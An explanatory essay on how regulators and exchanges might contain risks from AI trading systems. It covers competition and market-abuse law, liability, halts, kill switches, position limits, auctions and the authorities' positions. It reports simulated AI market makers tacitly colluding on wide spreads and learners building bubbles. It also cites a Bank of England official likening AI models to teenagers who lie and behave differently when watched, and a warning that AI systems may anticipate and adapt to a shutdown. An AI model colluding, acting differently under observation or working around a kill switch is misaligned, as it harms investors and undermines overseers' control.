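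If a simulated market crashes, the same crash may not happen in a real market. Researchers can change one assumption at a time until they find what caused the crash, then check whether that assumption holds in real markets. If the simulated market does not crash, a real one still could, but researchers have no crash to trace to its cause. They can only test the simulation again with new rivals, more copies of the trading systems and worse shocks, and repeat the tests when the systems have learned something new.

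## What can regulators and exchanges do?

Regulators and exchanges are better equipped to contain a crash than to stop learning traders from keeping spreads wide. An exchange can halt trading in a falling market whatever caused the fall, but tacit cooperation is usually legal.

### Why the law fits badly

Competition law mainly punishes agreements. The American Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing, and British law is similar. Under all three, a firm may watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, which is all that two market makers have done if their systems each learn to quote 4 cents.

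When the US Justice Department settled its case against the Nasdaq dealers in 1996, it required their firms to record a sample of traders' telephone calls and have someone listen to them. Regulators can't monitor learning market makers this way because these systems don't make calls.

Courts have a practical reason for insisting on an agreement. In 1962 the American lawyer Donald Turner asked what a judge could order firms to do if they had merely anticipated one another's reactions. Firms can obey an order to stop conspiring, but an order to ignore their rivals would require them to act irrationally. This objection is weaker for software, because an engineer can delete rivals' quotes from the data a system receives. But several of the simulated market makers kept their spreads wide without any record of past quotes, so an order to delete them might achieve little.

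Since January 2026, California has banned firms from using or supplying a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. This law could help if several firms bought the same system from one supplier, but it would not cover systems that firms trained separately.

Market-abuse law has a different gap. American prosecutors generally have to show that a trader meant to deceive others or lure them into trading. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation doesn't require proof of intent, and it covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals or that hold a price at an artificial level. But quotes with a 4-cent spread are genuine offers, and a speculator doesn't mislead anyone by buying less than it would under competition.

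The law applies more readily to bubble-building. The learners in Dou's simulation bought together, drew in trend followers and then sold to them. A European regulator could argue that the learners had made the price artificial. An American prosecutor would still have to prove that a person intended this, and the engineers may have trained the system only to make a profit.

Neither body of law suits cases where the traders themselves lose. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) point out that their Q-learning investors coordinated on leaving a fund when staying would have paid them more, whereas colluding sellers all gain. Nobody makes an illegal profit in such a run, so it is a matter for the authorities responsible for financial stability.

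### Changing who is liable, or for what

One proposal is to hold the firm that uses a system responsible for whatever the system does. Hall argued in 2024 that a manager who chooses a complex network over a simpler model must answer for any trouble the difference causes. Breeden took a similar view when answering questions after a speech in June 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *英国央行官员称AI模型犹如会说谎的青少年，智能体兴起或引发市场崩盘*, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie and behave differently when watched, and said a human must take responsibility for the model.

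This would spare regulators from proving an agreement or an intention, but they would still have to decide how to divide the blame for a joint result. In the earlier example of nine trend followers, a £1 shock moves the price by £10. If any one of them had stayed out, the price would have moved by £5, so each firm arguably caused £5 of the damage. Charging each firm £5 would bring in £45, although the traders together added only £9 to the original shock. Charging each firm £1 would give the right total, but each would then pay only a fifth of what its presence added.

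Responsibility is even less clear when small investors connect AI agents to their brokerage accounts. Foster and Sherman sent the SEC 13 questions on the subject in a letter that six other members of Congress also signed. They asked whether a broker can escape its duties by calling the agent a third-party tool that the customer chose, according to elmerdata's *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also regards liability and compensation as unresolved. Business Quarter reports that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what authority.

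Regulators could instead make rules about outcomes, such as a maximum spread or a limit on the regret that Hartline and colleagues' audit measures. They could do this without understanding the trading system, but they would need to know the market makers' costs. In the Glosten and Milgrom example, the break-even spread was 2p when one customer in ten was informed and 6p when three in ten were. A cap of 4p would therefore allow market makers a 2p markup in the first case and drive them away in the second.

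A third proposal is to regulate the learning methods. Regulators could require the no-internal-regret learning that produced competitive spreads in Onger and Foscari's model, or require systems to update their estimates for actions they did not take. An inspector could check either requirement before a system starts trading. But a method that prevents cooperation may still make prices more volatile, as the learner in Banerjee and Szydlowski's model did even though it updated both of its estimates. A rule written for Q-learning would also not cover traders built on language models. The FCA says in a speech about its strategy, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, that legislation "will never keep up" with the technology.

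Hall mentions a milder option of using deep learning to discover trading signals, then building those signals into simpler, more predictable programs. Hall believed in 2024 that firms were already doing this. This approach should make each system easier to control, though many firms could still discover the same signals and trade on them at the same time.

Liability seems the most workable of these proposals because firms know their own systems better than regulators do, but it would be hard to apply to cooperation. If cooperating earns a firm £10 million and regulators catch one case in ten, a fine must exceed £100 million to deter it. It may also be that nobody at the firm knew the system was cooperating.

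### Trading halts

A halt breaks the chain of automated reactions and gives slower traders time to notice that a price is too low. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. During the Flash Crash, a five-second pause in the futures market was enough to steady prices.

A halt does not change how anyone trades, though. If eleven trend followers are making each price move 10% larger than the last, they may continue when trading resumes unless enough bargain hunters have arrived during the halt.

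The threat of a halt can also cause selling. Suppose an index has fallen 6%. A trader estimates an even chance of a halt, and expects to lose another 4% if it still holds shares when one begins. Waiting therefore costs it 2% on average, so it will sell now if selling would cost it less than that. Its sale makes the halt more likely, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to sell.

This may have happened in China in January 2016, when exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move in the main share index and for the rest of the day after a 7% move. The market closed early on the first day of the rule and again three days later, when prices fell from the first limit to the second within about two minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, and the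 two limits were unusually close together. American exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the fall did not reach the next limit on any of them.

Learning traders could weaken or strengthen the rush to sell before a trading halt. Halts are so rare that a Q-learner would get little practice at selling ahead of them. But a language model has probably read about China's trading halts in January 2016, so it could expect a rush to sell without having been through one.

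Halting trading in single shares can also disrupt the pricing of funds that own them. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned, partly because traders could not get reliable prices for those shares.

### Switching off a faulty model

In the June speech, Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide controls, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. European exchanges must already be able to cancel a single member's orders. A kill switch for one AI model would have to stop trading by every firm using that model and, ideally, let other firms continue.

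The exchange would first have to know which orders came from that model. European firms must record which of their algorithms made each trading decision, but these records may not identify the supplier's model behind the algorithm. Firms might struggle to find out quickly. According to 凤凰网, the firms in the October 2026 UK survey got 53% of their most important AI systems from other companies, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth.

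Nobody has tried such a switch in a real crisis. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, freezing new orders after a fast fall prevented the extra damage from language-model traders, but the simulated market had other traders to take the opposite side. Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that firms may depend on AI so heavily that shutting it down does more harm than leaving it on. If a third of the market makers used the faulty model, the switch would remove their offers to buy just when sellers needed them. Danielsson adds that AI systems may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

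### Limits on positions and losses

A regulator could coordinate the limits that firms now choose separately. Suppose ten firms each sell everything once the price has fallen by a set amount, and each firm's sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. The result depends on whether they all have the same limit:

| Initial fall | Final fall if every limit is 3% | Final fall if limits are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10% |
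|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 3% | 8% | 5.5% |
| 6% | 11% | 11% |

Giving firms different limits helps with the middle-sized shock because fewer firms sell. It makes the small shock worse, and in the large one every firm still sells. Varying the risk rules did soften the worst falls in Kohli's more detailed simulation.

Smaller positions would help in both larger shocks. If the regulator halved every firm's maximum position, each sale would lower the price by about a quarter of a point, and the 8% fall would become 5.5%. But the firms could then buy only half as much when others needed to sell. A loss limit that stops a system from trading without making it sell avoids the forced sales, but the firm keeps a position that may go on losing money.

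### Price steps and auctions

Halts and limits do little to reduce cooperation between trading systems, but exchanges can also change how they match orders. A smaller tick makes undercutting cheaper, though in simulations it did not always narrow spreads.

In October 2016, the SEC began a two-year pilot that raised the tick from 1 cent to 5 cents for about 1,200 stocks of smaller companies. Spreads widened, but traders offered more shares at the best prices. A smaller tick should therefore make small trades cheaper but leave fewer shares available at the best prices for large orders, such as a pension fund's. The pilot did not study learning traders, so it cannot show whether tick size affects their cooperation.

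More radically, an exchange could replace continuous trading with frequent auctions. It would collect orders for, say, one second and then match them all at a single price. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to £10.02 and another 200 at up to £9.99, while sellers offer 300 at £10.00 or more and another 200 at £10.03 or more. The exchange could set a price of £10.01, at which 300 shares change hands. A system that needs 10 microseconds to react would no longer have an advantage over one that needs 50.

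Auctions would also slow a feedback loop. With one auction a second, ten rounds of buying by the eleven trend followers would take at least ten seconds instead of a fraction of a second. The followers would still amplify each move, so the delay helps only if other traders use it to trade against the move.

Auctions are less promising as a way to prevent cooperation. If one were held every second, future profits would still matter enough for the threat of punishment to sustain cooperation. Each result would also combine a second's worth of orders, so it could reveal more about a rival's behaviour than a single small price move does. Sannikov and Skrzypacz's proof that firms cannot collude depends partly on firms reacting to a continuous stream of noisy information, which auctions would interrupt. The simulated power generators that punished one another were bidding in a market that, like these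 auctions, set prices in rounds.

Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds until March 2020, so such auctions are practical. It then switched to continuous trading, which lets customers trade immediately and makes it easier to offset a risk in another market. If only one exchange adopted auctions, it could lose business to its competitors.

### Keeping traders different

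Regulators often recommend a diversity of models, but it is hard to say what should be diverse. In the UK survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of the firms' relationships for cloud services and computing power. This concentration is dangerous if a supplier fails or sends out a faulty update, but it does not necessarily mean that the firms trade alike, as Kohli's simulation showed.

The type of learning may matter more. Mixing Q-learners with language models, the two kinds that Anand and colleagues compared, could prevent them all from leaving a fund at once. It could also have unexpected results, as mixing models did in Saxena and colleagues' market.

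A supervisor could ask firms to run their systems on the same imaginary crisis and compare the orders the systems produce. If the orders were too similar, it could require the firms to hold more capital or take smaller positions. Hall fears that firms will lack a financial reason to pay for an unusual model, and either requirement would provide that reason. However, some firms would end up using a model they believe to be worse.

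### Public aims in a private objective

Breeden has suggested that trading agents' objectives might include public-policy aims, and the Bank of England's work with other authorities could explore this. The simplest way to include them would be to subtract a penalty from the profit that a system learns to maximise.

The two market makers each earn $2.00 a period with a 4-cent spread and $0.50 with a 1-cent spread. Suppose each system's reward falls by $0.60 for every cent of spread above 1 cent. A 4-cent spread then earns each a reward of $2.00 − $1.80 = $0.20, which is less than the $0.50 from a 1-cent spread, so both do better when they compete.

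If better-informed customers arrive and cost the market makers 3 cents an order, a 4-cent spread leaves a profit of 1 cent an order, or $0.50 a period. The penalty is still $1.80, so the system's reward is −$1.30 and it learns to stop quoting. The designer could adjust the penalty for risk, but would need to know how much informed customers cost the market makers. A spread cap is difficult for the same reason.

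Hall describes a general problem in which a system optimises whatever measure its designers choose, and a measure that matches the public interest at first may later stop doing so. A firm that leaves out the penalty would also earn more than its rivals, so a regulator would have to inspect every system's objective. There is no evidence so far that such a penalty would work in a real market.

### Where the authorities stand

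In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called for AI-specific stress tests and for the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers by the end of the year, which would let regulators directly oversee the services these companies provide to financial firms.

Breeden rejected the criticism in an April letter, which lawmakers published two weeks later, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In the letter, Breeden agreed that stress tests are valuable and described scenario analysis and market simulations, but did not promise a separate AI stress test. The government had not yet designated any supplier. Breeden could cite a lot of monitoring and research, but no new rule for learning traders.

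The Bank's tone has since become more urgent. In October 2025, Hall told the committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. If concerned, it would normally speak to the firms involved before going to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In June 2026, Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that keeping a human in the loop for every action was probably unrealistic. By November, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

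Business Quarter reports that the Bank's policy committee, in the November *Financial Stability Report*, accepted that interacting agents could put markets under pressure even if each one did what its owner intended. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority, but it judged that agents still played a limited part in the most important financial functions.

Most other official work addresses firms one at a time. In June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, opened a consultation on good practice in adopting AI. It called on financial institutions to create safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026). The consultation's 12 practices cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. In late November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic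 AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. ESMA's February briefing also focuses on individual firms. In August, elmerdata still described the SEC in the United States as silent on trading by AI agents.

### Act now or wait?

One argument for waiting is that no incident has been confirmed. Only 22% of firms in the UK survey had agents with conditional autonomy, and very few had agents with more. Learning systems can also make prices more accurate and trading cheaper, and markets could lose those benefits if regulators guard against the wrong danger. The Global Risk Institute reports that several participants at a Canadian workshop in October 2025 thought the greatest long-term risk might be innovating too slowly. Regulators can also act quickly when they must. The SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares five weeks after the Flash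 Crash.

Europe's full rules on algorithmic trading took effect only in January 2018, almost eight years after the flash crash of May 2010. Breeden warns that firms' cautious use of agents "could change quickly". Some damage may also be hard to reverse. In Aldridge's model, market makers who left the market did not come back when trend-chasing returned to its earlier level.

The best time to act depends on the safeguard. Changes to tick sizes, auctions or learning methods would affect trading every day, and the evidence for them comes mostly from simulations, so it makes sense to test them further first. Recording which model is behind each order would cost much less, and it has to begin before a crisis so that an exchange can identify the model it needs to switch off.

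Cooperation causes no crash and may leave no obvious trace, so regulators would have to look for it rather than wait for an incident. The FCA already receives a billion rows of market data a day and is exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring. To detect cooperation, it would also need to know how firms' systems learn and what their market makers lose to informed customers.
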